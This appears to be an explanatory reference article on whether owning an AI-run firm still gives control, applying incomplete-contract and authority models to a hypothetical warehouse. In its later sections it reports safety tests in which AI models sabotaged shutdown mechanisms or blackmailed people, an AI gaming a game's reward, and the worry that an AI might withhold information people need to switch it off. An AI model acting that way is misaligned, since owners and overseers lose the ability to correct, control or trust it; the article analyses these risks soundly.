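# Ownership and residual control rights as anchors of human ends in automated firms

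## What it means to own a firm that runs itself

In the usual economic account, owning a firm means having the right to decide whatever contracts and laws leave open about its buildings, machines and money. Owners have used that right to choose the firm's purpose, whether profit, growth, a family's income or some public purpose. They have mostly relied on managers and employees, who carried out their wishes more or less faithfully. In an automated firm, AI systems make all the operational decisions (pricing, buying, hiring, planning), though people may still own it. Whether the owner's right still matters in such a firm depends on what that right consists of.

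Suppose Ruth is the only human owner of a warehouse firm that rents storage space to growers and small manufacturers. The firm is run by AI agents, which are software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself. One agent resets the price of a pallet space every hour. Another finds and signs suppliers, such as hauliers, forklift mechanics and the electricity company. A third plans expansion and has just taken an option on the plot next door. Ruth gets a monthly report and whatever profit the agents don't reinvest.

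On an ordinary day the owner decides nothing, but she could order the pricing agent to charge growers less, or she could drop the option on the plot or sell the firm. An owner with a good human manager is in much the same position, and nobody doubts that he owns his firm.

### Control and income

Ruth's lease, supply agreements and customer contracts don't settle what happens if a customer turns up with four tonnes of used lithium batteries. Contracts that don't settle what happens in every situation that may arise are called incomplete, and all real contracts are incomplete. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture in economics, Hart (2017) recalls that he and Sanford Grossman asked in 1983 who has the right to decide about the things a contract leaves out. They called this right the residual control right and concluded that owning an asset means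 holding this right over it. Ruth can accept or refuse the batteries because she owns the building, whatever she knows about batteries. The same right gives her bargaining power over anyone who needs the building.

Ruth's instructions to her agents have gaps too. She told the pricing agent to fill the warehouse at the best price it could get, but not what to do about the charity that has stored blankets there at half rate for nine years. Ruth has the right to decide that, but the agent decides it until she steps in.

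Ruth also has the residual claim, which is the right to the firm's income left after everyone else has been paid. It is easy to confuse with ownership because the same person so often has both. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the AI company filed to sell shares to the public, describes share classes that separate the two. Its Class N shares, which belong mainly to strategic business partners, carry the same economic rights as the ordinary Class A shares but no votes, except where the law requires them. Its Class T shares carry no economic rights but let a trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elect and remove a majority of the board. A single Class F share, also without economic rights, gives a company organised by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files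 Its S-1*, reads this as leaving the founders largely in charge for as long as enough of them stay, since together with the employees they can overrule the trust.

Hart argues that investors who are promised a share of a firm's profit may not receive it. The manager can pay herself a large salary or reinvest the profit instead of paying dividends, and the contract will probably not forbid either. Investors therefore ask for votes as protection. An AI agent running the firm draws no salary, but it can still withhold dividends by reinvesting the profit.

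Control can also change hands without any transfer of shares. Under a debt contract, in Hart's account, the borrower keeps control as long as she makes her payments. If she misses one, control passes to the lender, who may sell the assets. Hart also cites a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of start-up financing, in which investors could gain control of the board if earnings fell below an agreed level. If Ruth's expansion agent is allowed to borrow to build a second warehouse, it can put her residual control rights at risk through what looks like an operational decision.

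### The chain of control

In a company with thousands of shareholders, the shareholders elect directors rather than vote on everyday operating decisions. The directors appoint the officers, including the chief executive, and can dismiss them. The officers run operations, largely by telling employees what to do. Each group chooses and can remove the one below it, and information passes up from the shop floor to the shareholders through accounts and reports.

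Automation enters this chain at the bottom. AI agents first take over employees' tasks, then officers' decisions about prices, suppliers and staff. In an automated firm, they have replaced people throughout the last link, the running of operations. People can still elect the directors and appoint the person or AI that runs the firm. AI agents have already run small shops under human owners. A draft law in Delaware concerns companies managed by an AI agent, where automation reaches one link higher. Automation would reach the top link if software cast shareholders' votes.

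Ruth's own chain of control is short. She is the only shareholder, she elected herself director, and she has three software licences in place of a chief executive. On paper she has lost nothing. But automation has also changed the information that comes back to her, because the agents now write the monthly report on their own work.

### Means and ends

Ruth can decide what the firm is for and leave the agents to work out how to achieve it. She might decide, for example, that it exists to give her a steady income and to keep storage cheap for local growers. But once the agents' choices determine the firm's purpose, she has given up that decision too, and this can happen without anyone intending it.

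Suppose the firm makes £200,000 a year. Each year the expansion agent puts the whole profit into a project that returns 9%, because Ruth's savings account pays only 4%. Every one of these decisions is correct by the measure she gave it. After ten years the firm makes about £473,000 a year, but Ruth has received none of the profit, and growth has become the firm's purpose without her choosing it.

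The best-documented case of this division of labour is Anthropic, which is not an automated firm but uses its AI model Claude to build the next versions of Claude. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming tool and found that people typically made most of the planning decisions (what to do), while Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the same split among the company's own engineers, who still supply the goal but no longer have to supply the method.

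One experiment in that account shows how much AI agents can do once people have set the goal. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between what the weak supervisor managed alone and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment after people chose the problem and the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People could also define success in advance, which Ruth would have trouble doing for "keep storage cheap for growers without going broke".

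The choice of direction may not stay with humans either. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone on a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. The best model's suggestion was judged better than the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked these moments because the human had chosen badly, so the figures don't fairly compare human and machine judgement. But they do show the models improving at a kind of decision that is close to the border between means and ends.

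### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Anthropic disclosed in an amended share filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Before February 2025, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits. These figures measure how much of the code Claude writes. An engineer who tells Claude what to build and checks the result still makes the decisions.

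Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work Claude leads is more relevant. The company introduced this measure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, estimating that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while people supervise, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

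*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the technology site IT之家, describes Anthropic's method for estimating how much of its work Claude does. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude investigated how each kind of task got done, and a separate Claude rated how automated it was. The estimate therefore relies heavily on Claude's own work, which puts Anthropic in the same position as Ruth with her monthly report.

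The supervision is largely automatic too. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). A monitoring system screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. IT之家 adds that other monitors review finished work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. The 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000, go to a person. The monitors make that selection, though they may well choose the right ones.

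### Two answers

One answer to Ruth's situation is that ownership keeps the firm's ends human, because she can replace the agents or switch them off. Hart's theory gives this some support. In his example, buying a coal mine gives the buyer control over it because the mine's manager is usually somewhat replaceable; if the manager were indispensable, the purchase would not be worth much. Software looks about as replaceable as a manager can be. Ruth can drop it without notice, and if a rival vendor sells something similar, she can have that running within a week. She doesn't need to follow the hourly prices, any more than an airline's shareholders need to follow the fuel contracts. She only needs to be able to tell whether the firm as a whole is doing what she wants, and to get rid of the agents if it isn't.

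The other answer is that Ruth's control becomes nominal. She keeps the right to decide, but her decisions no longer change what the firm does. She may be unable to judge the agents' work, since everything she knows about the firm comes through them. One Anthropic employee, describing days when everything breaks, said, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." That employee worked with the system daily, while Ruth reads a report once a month. She may also be unable to refuse what the agents do. If every other warehouse in the county reprices by the hour, she would have to replace any pricing agent she dismissed with another that does the same thing. And she may be unable to enforce her decisions if the agents hold the passwords and the supplier accounts and nobody else knows how to open the loading doors.

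The first answer seems right about any particular agent but is much less convincing about agents in general. Ruth could replace one agent with another whenever she liked and still be unable to do without them. Agents as a class would then be as indispensable as the manager in Hart's example. The second answer can prove too much. Many absentee owners have understood very little about their firms and still dismissed the management when the dividends stopped. Their ownership was more than nominal because they had some sign of trouble that the managers could not suppress, and somebody else to put in charge.

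### Five conditions

The right answer will therefore vary from firm to firm, and it helps to ask the same questions about each. The five conditions below were devised for this reference and don't come from any statute or economic model. A firm can meet each condition to varying degrees.

1. A human holds the right. Test: can one name the person, or group of people, who may decide whatever contracts and law leave open?
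2. That human can know what the firm does. Test: could she find out what it did last month, and why, from a source that the AI does not control?
3. She can change or stop it. Test: if she gave the order tonight, would the firm act differently tomorrow?
4. She has room to choose. Test: is there more than one course that the firm could take and survive?
5. She can have the right enforced. Test: if the order met with refusal, would a court, or somebody with the keys, make it stick?

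Ruth easily meets the first condition. The second is doubtful until she pays someone to walk round the warehouse and count pallets. The third depends on who has the administrator's password and whether anything else could run the firm at short notice. The fourth depends mostly on her competitors. She probably meets the fifth for now, because the building is in a country with courts and bailiffs, though a bailiff can change a lock more easily than he can unwind nine hundred supply contracts that an agent signed in her name. The list leaves out income because Ruth could go on collecting all the profit while failing the last four conditions.

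## Why ownership gives control, and what changes when the workers are machines

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) illustrates the owner's right with a publisher and a printer. The publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book and then learns that a second print run would be profitable, but the contract doesn't provide for one. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print more. The publisher can start the run if it owns the press. Otherwise it has to make the printer an offer, and the printer can refuse or hold out for more.

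Grossman and Hart assume that both sides know what the second run is worth and can bargain at no cost. On those assumptions, the run goes ahead whoever owns the press, and ownership only changes how the two sides share the gain. But the share people expect affects how much effort and money they put into a business, so ownership also affects the size of the gain.

### How ownership changes investment

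The argument starts with someone making an investment that pays off mainly in one business relationship, such as learning how a particular machine behaves. Then something comes up that the contract doesn't cover, and the parties bargain over it. Each party's share depends on what it would have left if the talks failed, which depends largely on who owns the assets. The investment also has to be hard to write into a contract, since otherwise the parties could agree on it and pay for it in advance.

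Suppose Ruth employed a human manager, Tom, in place of her agents, and the warehouse depended on one stacking crane. Tom can learn the crane's quirks and the growers' habits at a cost to him of £30,000, mostly in evenings and weekends. The skill would be useless anywhere else, but it would add £50,000 to the firm's income, so Ruth and Tom together would gain £20,000.

If Ruth owns the crane, earning the extra 50 requires both her permission to use it and Tom's skill. Neither gets any of the 50 if they fall out, so the usual assumption is that they split it equally, 25 each. Tom has already spent 30 on learning and can't get it back by leaving, so he ends up 5 worse off than if he had learned nothing. Tom expects this, so he doesn't learn, and the net gain of 20 is lost. Economists call this hold-up. After one party has invested, the other uses that party's dependence to demand better terms.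 This happens even if Ruth isn't greedy, because an even split gives Tom 50% of the gain and he needs 60% to cover his costs.

If Tom owns the crane and needs nobody else, he keeps the whole 50 and gains 20. If the growers would deal only with Ruth, he would still have to share with her and would get 25, even though he owned the crane.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, make a similar point with a yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer, a tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to reach agreement with both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split gives him 80, which is less than the cost of learning, so he doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can replace the skipper, and a two-way split gives the chef 120, which is more than the cost. The chef gains from the tycoon's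 ownership, although he owns nothing himself, because they don't have to share the 240 with the skipper.

Giving one person control takes it away from another. If Tom owned the crane, Ruth would have less reason to spend time finding customers for it. An owner can't solve this problem by promising to interfere only when it helps. As Grossman and Hart point out, nobody can list the relevant decisions in advance, so the owner has nothing definite to promise.

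The theory also explains how owning a thing can give control over people. In Hart and Moore's model, the owner's only right is to keep others from using the asset. Ruth can dismiss Tom and keep the crane and the rest of the staff, whereas a customer who dislikes Tom's work can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Staff who expect to need the crane next year therefore have a reason to please Ruth. This control is indirect and partial, and it works only on people who want to use the asset again.

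### Owned, rented and self-directed AI

Suppose an AI that Ruth owns outright now does Tom's job. A copy of the model runs on her own computers, and she owns the records and adjustments that fit it to the warehouse. She pays 30 to train it on the crane and the growers, and because she has nobody to bargain with, she keeps the 50 and gains 20. Tom could resign or threaten to, and a whole staff can walk out together, but a model on Ruth's own computers can't take its skill to the warehouse across the road.

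The theory has always distinguished control over people from control over things. Hart notes that an employer can limit a person's hold-up power, for example with a non-compete clause, but can never control a person as fully as a machine. In his example, a manager borrows 100 for a project that will yield 120, then threatens halfway through to leave unless the lender reduces the debt. If the project is worth nothing without her and the two bargain as equals, the debt falls to 60, and a lender who foresees this won't lend. An owned AI removes that threat and may also shirk less, so ownership would give a firm more control over it than the firm ever had over human staff. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that most people dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an AI agent's rewards so that it doesn't shirk.

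Ruth, however, only rents her agents. Say she spends 30 fitting the firm around the pricing agent by cleaning up old records, rewriting customer contracts and connecting the crane. These changes add 50, but only with that agent. When the licence comes up for renewal, the supplier can raise the fee to take half the gain. Ruth then gets 25 for the 30 she spent and loses 5, as Tom did. If she foresees this, she won't adapt the firm.

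The supplier can also change what it supplies. In Hart's account of a power plant built beside a coal mine, the contract doesn't say how much ash the coal may contain. The mine can deliver high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and then charge the plant heavily for switching back. An AI supplier could likewise replace Ruth's agent with a version that costs less to run but is worse at handling unusual requests, such as the one about lithium batteries. A licence that promises "access to the service" probably allows this.

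How much the supplier can take depends on what Ruth could keep if she moved to a rival. If she could carry 40 of the 50 with her, she and the supplier would bargain over only the remaining 10. She would get 40 plus half of that 10, or 45, and come out 15 ahead. She would break even if she could carry just 10. Hold-up by AI suppliers is therefore serious when almost nothing transfers, but fairly mild when records are portable and several suppliers compete, in which case renting can give Ruth nearly as much as owning.

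The harder case is an AI that pursues aims of its own. Suppose Ruth owns the model and has paid the 30, but training has left it with the aim of keeping the crane moving, which differs slightly from making money or serving growers. It moves pallets all night and adds 20 instead of 50, so Ruth loses 10. She owns the computers and the files and has the right to switch them off, but owning them doesn't give her the AI's effort, just as owning the crane didn't give her Tom's.

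Hadfield and Koh compare this problem to an incomplete contract. A developer can't specify AI systems' rewards for every situation, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down, and in which Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. These were safety tests of 2025 models, so they don't show how often a warehouse agent would behave this way. But they rule out the assumption that an AI will follow its owner's aims simply because she owns it.

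If Ruth can retrain or replace such a model, then after some delay and expense she is in the same position as an owner with a good model. If nothing else can run the crane, the model has the hold-up power of an indispensable manager. But Tom would have named a price, which Ruth could have accepted or refused. A model with the wrong aim may just keep moving pallets, with no price for her to consider, so the bargaining on which the theory depends never begins.

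### Agents inside other firms' platforms

Even an AI that Ruth owns, and that does exactly what she wants, has to work with things she doesn't own. Suppose her supplier agent books hauliers through her account on an online freight exchange. She may book a lorry by hand, but the exchange's terms could forbid software from doing it for her, or leave it unclear whether software may.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, treat the power to settle that question as a separate residual control right. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to let an automated agent do what she could already do in the account herself, and nothing more. She keeps the account and must be able to withdraw the permission. The right gives her no claim on the platform's servers or data.

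They compare three ways of allocating control in a model with a user, an agent provider and a platform. If the platform may refuse automated agents at its discretion, it can protect itself against fraud and overload, but it can also wait until the others have invested and then demand a share. With the numbers used above, three parties who could each block the deal might get less than 17 apiece out of the 50, and Ruth would not spend 30 for that. If the user has an unconditional right to delegate, this hold-up problem shrinks, but the agent provider has too little reason to prevent harm to the platform or to other people. Zhang and Xu favour a conditional rule, under which the platform must admit any agent that meets a verifiable standard for authorisation, security and record-keeping, and may refuse any other.

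They don't think one rule suits every platform. A shopping agent mainly saves its user time, and their example is the dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. They use the dispute between WeChat and ByteDance's assistant Doubao to represent agents in messaging accounts, which read what other people wrote. Their simulations use illustrative values, not estimates from either dispute, so the case for certification rests on their reasoning. Certification also leaves a lot of power with whoever writes the standard. For Ruth, the lesson is that a platform can disable part of her firm without acquiring any shares in it.

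### When the firm can copy what its workers know

So far Tom's knowledge of the growers has stayed in his head, where Ruth can't own it. In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens when AI can turn such knowledge into records and models that a firm can copy. They are answering Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among the people on the spot.

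Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. All three invest, then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. In half of those orders, a manager joins before headquarters and can count only on what he could do alone. In a sixth, he joins when headquarters is there but the other manager isn't, and in a third he joins last. He weights the three situations by these fractions when he decides how much to invest.

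Two quantities then decide who should own the cafés. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more a manager's investment yields when headquarters controls both cafés instead of just his own. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the ordinary yield that he could get by himself if he owned his café. Central ownership multiplies the one-sixth term by λ but wipes out the one-half term, since a manager without a café can do nothing alone. It gives managers the stronger incentive when

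λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could get 20% of the yield alone, central ownership is certain to be better when coordination raises the yield by more than 60%. Central ownership can be better below that point too, because it also strengthens headquarters' incentive to invest.

Hayek's argument enters as a restriction on what headquarters can own. Suppose each café is useless without its manager's local knowledge and nobody can take that knowledge from him. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the café, while the manager loses the fallback that made him invest, so the managers should own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this case through two channels. It turns local knowledge into something headquarters can hold, which brings back the condition above. It also lets headquarters process far more information at once. With N cafés, of which headquarters can keep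 track of only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

In a chain of ten cafés with 20% autonomy and a coordination gain of half, λ is 1.5. If headquarters can follow two cafés, λ would have to exceed 6.2 for central ownership to win. Once headquarters can follow nine, the threshold falls to about 1.4 and central ownership wins.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their evidence on local managers includes Mrs. Fields Cookies, where a computer system in the 1980s gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough and when to give away samples. The co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". They also report that the four largest American retailers' market share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and that firms which invest heavily in information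 technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff. These findings fit the predictions, but most concern older technology, and retail concentration has other possible causes. Even in a concentrated industry, big chains could leave their local managers plenty of discretion.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. Much of what makes a franchise work, such as marketing skill and supply-chain experience, is at headquarters, while many local decisions already follow a manual. A restaurant owner with a capable AI could do her own demand forecasting and leave the chain. Goldfarb adds that one person with AI may be able to do the work of whole departments, and that the technology is spreading fast, with 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 having used generative AI by late 2024.

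Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move outwards, but they expect the gains from coordination to matter more where local businesses depend heavily on one another. The disagreement is largely about who will hold the copied knowledge and how widely available strong models will be. If Tom's knowledge goes into records Ruth owns, she is in a stronger position than when she employed him, but if it goes into a supplier's model, the supplier gains what Tom lost.

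Neither side focuses on whether people keep control at all. Goldfarb makes his claim about individual empowerment on the condition that AI "remains under human control". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that even a fully automated economy would have incomplete contracts, so AI agents throughout it might need residual control rights to deal with the unexpected. That makes sense for a Mars rover, which may have to wait more than twenty minutes to exchange signals with Earth, but in a firm it would give an AI agent the right that defines ownership.

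### Could a clever contract replace ownership?

The main theoretical objection is that ownership may be unnecessary even for encouraging investment, the purpose the theory gives it. As Hart recounts, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that a contract can reward an investment that no court can observe, as long as the parties can.

Suppose a mine manager's true cost of supplying coal is 10, and her contract pays her partly according to her cost, so she is tempted to report 16. The power plant, which knows the true cost, may challenge her by claiming it is 10. She then pays a large fine to a third party and chooses whether to supply at the midpoint, 13. If her cost really were 16, she would lose 3 by supplying. Since it is 10, she gains 3, so she supplies, which shows that she lied, and the plant collects the fine. If she declines, the challenge fails and the plant pays a fine too. She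 would lose money by lying, and the plant would lose money by challenging her falsely, so she reports her true cost from the start. The contract can then reward her for cutting costs, just as owning the mine would have.

Hart doesn't dispute the logic. Theorists can preserve a role for ownership by assuming that the parties don't mind risk, can't use third parties and can always renegotiate, but he says he isn't comfortable with those assumptions. His main reply is that eighteen years after the paper appeared, he knows of no real contract that works this way, most likely because people aren't fully rational. With Moore he developed a different account, in which a contract sets what each side feels entitled to. Someone who feels they got less than that keeps to the letter of the agreement and does a worse job.

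He tested this in a laboratory with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder. A seller's cost would be either 10 or 16. Before knowing which, buyers could fix the price near 10, which lost them the trade if the cost was high, or keep the right to choose any price up to 16. Fully rational buyers would always keep the choice. A significant fraction fixed the price instead, and they earned more, because sellers often felt unfairly treated and retaliated when the buyer chose the price later.

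This reply may not carry over to machines. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play a hold-up game that people had played in an earlier experiment. A seller could spend 8 to adapt a product, raising its value to the only possible buyer from 10 to 22. The buyer then named a price.

| What the contract said | Human pairs in which the seller invested | AI pairs (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol) |
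|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| Buyer may buy at 15, or offer another price | 67.2% | 0% |
| Buyer may buy at 15, or not at all | 90.9% | 100% |

The agents did almost exactly what the theory predicts for rational players. In the main games and their variants, 5,194 sellers had to decide whether to invest while the buyer was still free to name the price, and only 2 did. The agents also didn't punish stingy buyers. When Yao and colleagues told 768 seller agents that they had already adapted the product and now faced a very low offer, all of them accepted. One explained that "rejecting buys no future leverage". The games were one-off and allowed no free conversation, so agents that deal with each other every week might behave differently. The games also varied only the contract, not who owned what.

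Still, the result suggests that AI agents lack the sense of fairness that softens hold-up between people, so a firm whose agents bargain with a supplier's agents should expect to lose whatever its contracts don't protect. And if human irrationality keeps Maskin and Tirole's contracts out of use, agents that reason like this might be able to use them, and ownership would then matter less for investment than it does now.

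### What the theory takes for granted

The theory explains who should own an asset so that people invest efficiently in using it. It does not show that a firm will do what its owner wants. By this standard, the best arrangement in the 30/50 example is whichever one secures the gain of 20, whether Tom or Ruth receives it.

Grossman and Hart also say that they "virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control". In their model a single manager runs each firm and receives its whole return, so the firm does what its owner decides. They assume that three of the conditions Ruth has to worry about are met: the owner knows what is going on, her orders take effect, and she can have her right enforced.

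Even with those assumptions, Ruth's wishes may not prevail. Once the investments are made, bargaining leads to the same efficient decision whoever owns the asset, as with the second print run. Suppose Ruth values keeping the charity's blankets in the warehouse at 5, and somebody else would gain 8 from the space. The blankets go, and because Ruth is the owner, she is paid at least 5 to give up her purpose. If she would refuse any price, then keeping the blankets there is worth more to her than 5.

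*Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* argues that theorists of this school implicitly treat residual control rights as perfectly enforced, even though an asset has many attributes and other people can capture some of them when measuring and policing their use is costly. Ruth's warehouse includes floor space, an address, a power supply, customer records and a computing budget. An agent that spends a tenth of that budget on work nobody asked for has taken part of the asset without changing who owns it, and Ruth can bargain over that use or stop it only if she finds out.

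## What happens when the decision-maker knows more than the owner

Grossman and Hart assume that an owner knows what happens in her firm. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, drop that assumption. They distinguish formal authority, which is the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A board can overrule the chief executive, and the chief executive can reject any proposal from a division. But they usually approve the proposals they receive, because the people who made them know more about the matter.

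### A model of rubber-stamping

In the model, an owner and an agent have several projects to choose from that at first look alike. At least one would be a disaster, so anyone who has learned nothing would rather do nothing, which pays zero, than pick one blindly. The owner's best project pays her B. The agent's favourite pays her aB on average, where a is congruence, the degree to which the agent's preferred choice also serves the owner. If a is 0.2, for example, his favourite is worth on average a fifth as much to her as her own.

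The owner learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. An informed owner picks her best project, whatever the agent says. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, since aB is better than nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before the cost of finding out, the owner gets on average

EB + (1 − E)eaB,

and the agent has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. Aghion and Tirole call her acceptance rubber-stamping. It sounds like negligence, but in the model it is the best she can do with what she knows.

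Here are some illustrative numbers, with B = 100.

| | Human-run firm | Automated firm, high congruence | Automated firm, low congruence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner informed (E) | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Agent informed (e) | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Congruence (a) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Agent decides | 30% | 97% | 97% |
| Owner gets | 68 | 89 | 21 |
| Owner's loss if she gave up the right to decide | 12 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

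In the human-run firm, the owner gets 50 from the projects she picks and 18 from the ones the manager picks. In both automated firms, she picks almost no projects. The last row shows what she would lose by permanently giving the agent the final say, if both kept the same chances of being informed. The loss is Ee(1 − a)B, because the right to overrule matters only when both are informed and they disagree. If the owner is informed 2% of the time, the right is worth very little to her, even when the agent serves her badly.

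She loses almost all her real authority either way, so whether the firm serves her ends depends on congruence. With these numbers, the automated firm is better for her than the human-run one if a is above 0.68. The low-congruence agent is no less competent than the other and just as well informed, but its goals differ from hers.

The common complaint that investors know too little to steer firms therefore has some force, but counting decisions exaggerates the problem. Ruth could use her 2% on the decisions that matter most, such as whether to build a second warehouse or pay a dividend. If those accounted for half of the firm's value to her, she would get about 60 even with a = 0.2. But she would have to recognise them, and her expansion agent made growth the firm's purpose through ten annual decisions that each looked correct.

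### What a veto adds

Ruth can always refuse a proposal. So far that has not helped her, because Aghion and Tirole assume that a is above zero, so even a poor proposal is better than doing nothing. They discuss agents whose choices would lose the owner money only briefly, outside the main model. If a is −0.3, each of the agent's choices costs her 30. She then loses about 27 on average if she keeps accepting proposals, and gets 0 if she refuses them all.

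The veto limits Ruth's losses only if she knows that she needs it. Suppose she thinks a is equally likely to be 0.9 or −0.3. The average is 0.3, so she accepts every proposal, never uses the veto, and expects about 31. If she had the same veto but could tell which kind of agent she had, she would accept proposals from the good one, refuse them from the bad one, and expect about 46.

Ruth can also use her veto to get information. Aghion and Tirole describe an owner who knows that some project would lose her money, but not which one. She can withhold approval until the agent proves that his proposal isn't that project. Ruth could refuse to take an option on any land until she has a surveyor's report and a written price from the seller. This works only with what economists call hard information, which the recipient can verify. The expansion agent's assurance that the land next door is a bargain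 is soft information, because she can't verify it.

Often the agent will have acted before Ruth hears of it. In a variant that Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent goes ahead and the owner can reverse his decision afterwards at a cost. If reversing a decision costs 40, she reverses one that would cost her 100 and accepts one that would cost her 15. Urgency also gives the agent more control. When investigating a proposal delays it, the owner investigates less if the opportunity will expire sooner, and an hourly price expires very soon. Refusing every proposal may also leave her worse off than the payoff of zero the model assumes, since an idle warehouse still has electricity bills and waiting customers.

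### Why an owner might prefer not to know

If a human agent expects the owner to overrule him, he has less reason to look for good projects. In the human-run firm again, if the agent's effort is proportional to his chance of getting his way, then when the owner's chance of being informed drops from 0.5 to 0.2, the agent's chance of being informed rises from 0.6 to 0.96. The owner gets 66 instead of 68 and saves whatever she was spending on becoming informed. If the agent's effort had stayed the same, she would have got only 49.

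The owner also has to convince the decision-maker that she won't interfere. Aghion and Tirole point out that a promise to play golf won't convince him, because nothing holds her to it. Taking on more subordinates than she can keep track of does convince him, and in their model an organisation of the optimal size always leaves its owner overloaded.

This reason for ignorance mostly disappears with a well-made AI agent, which works just as hard when Ruth is watching. But she may still see little point in watching. An extra percentage point on E is worth 0.64 to the owner of the human-run firm. In the automated firm it is worth 0.80 if a is 0.2, but only 0.11 if a is 0.9. An owner who wrongly believes that her agent is congruent will therefore not bother to watch, although she has the most to gain from watching. In a company with thousands of shareholders, each gains even less.

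In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply Aghion and Tirole's model to AI. They compare an AI's training rewards to an incomplete contract, and add that developers don't know how to measure some of what they want. OpenAI once rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Even careful developers should therefore expect a to be below 1.

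Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw from the model the idea that an AI's behaviour may depend on what it believes people know. They ask whether people could have information about an AI's performance that the AI ignores, and suggest that an AI acting strategically might withhold the information a person would need to use its off switch.

A result of Aghion and Tirole's makes this worry more precise. Suppose the agent can tell the owner something that makes her investigation easier. If she becomes informed, she picks her favourite project, and the agent gets only a fraction of the benefit his own favourite would have brought him. He gains by telling her only if that fraction is larger than e, his own chance of being informed, so he gains less from telling her as e rises. A manager with e = 0.6 will share what he knows if he keeps more than 60% of his benefit, while an agent with e = 0.99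 has to keep more than 99%.

This applies only to an AI that has aims of its own and protects them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call their discussion of such systems speculative. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they may still behave in undesirable ways. An agent with no agenda can still leave Ruth uninformed because nobody asked it for the right report.

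### Dividing decisions between people and AI

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model an AI that investigates projects in place of the owner and finds her best one with probability E. A human agent looks for the project he himself prefers. For example, a lorry driver might prefer a route through a friend's town so he can have lunch there. The owner gives the final decision to either the AI or the agent.

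The agent makes less effort as the AI improves, and he may "fall asleep at the wheel". In the simplest version of the model, with a = 0.9 and B = 100, an owner without AI gets 90. If an AI that finds the answer 30% of the time has the final say, the agent's chance of being informed falls from 1 to 0.7, and the owner gets 30 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 90, or about 74. An AI with the final say has to find the answer about 89% of the time before the owner is better off than without AI. She may prefer an AI that is less reliable than the best available, or one whose suggestions the agent dislikes so much that he does his own research.

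Once nobody is left to motivate, these arguments no longer apply, and the owner should want the most reliable AI she can get. But Athey and colleagues assume, except in a variant with a biased AI, that an informed AI picks the project the owner would have picked. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, its congruence is 1, which Ruth can't take for granted.

### Options the supplier has already narrowed

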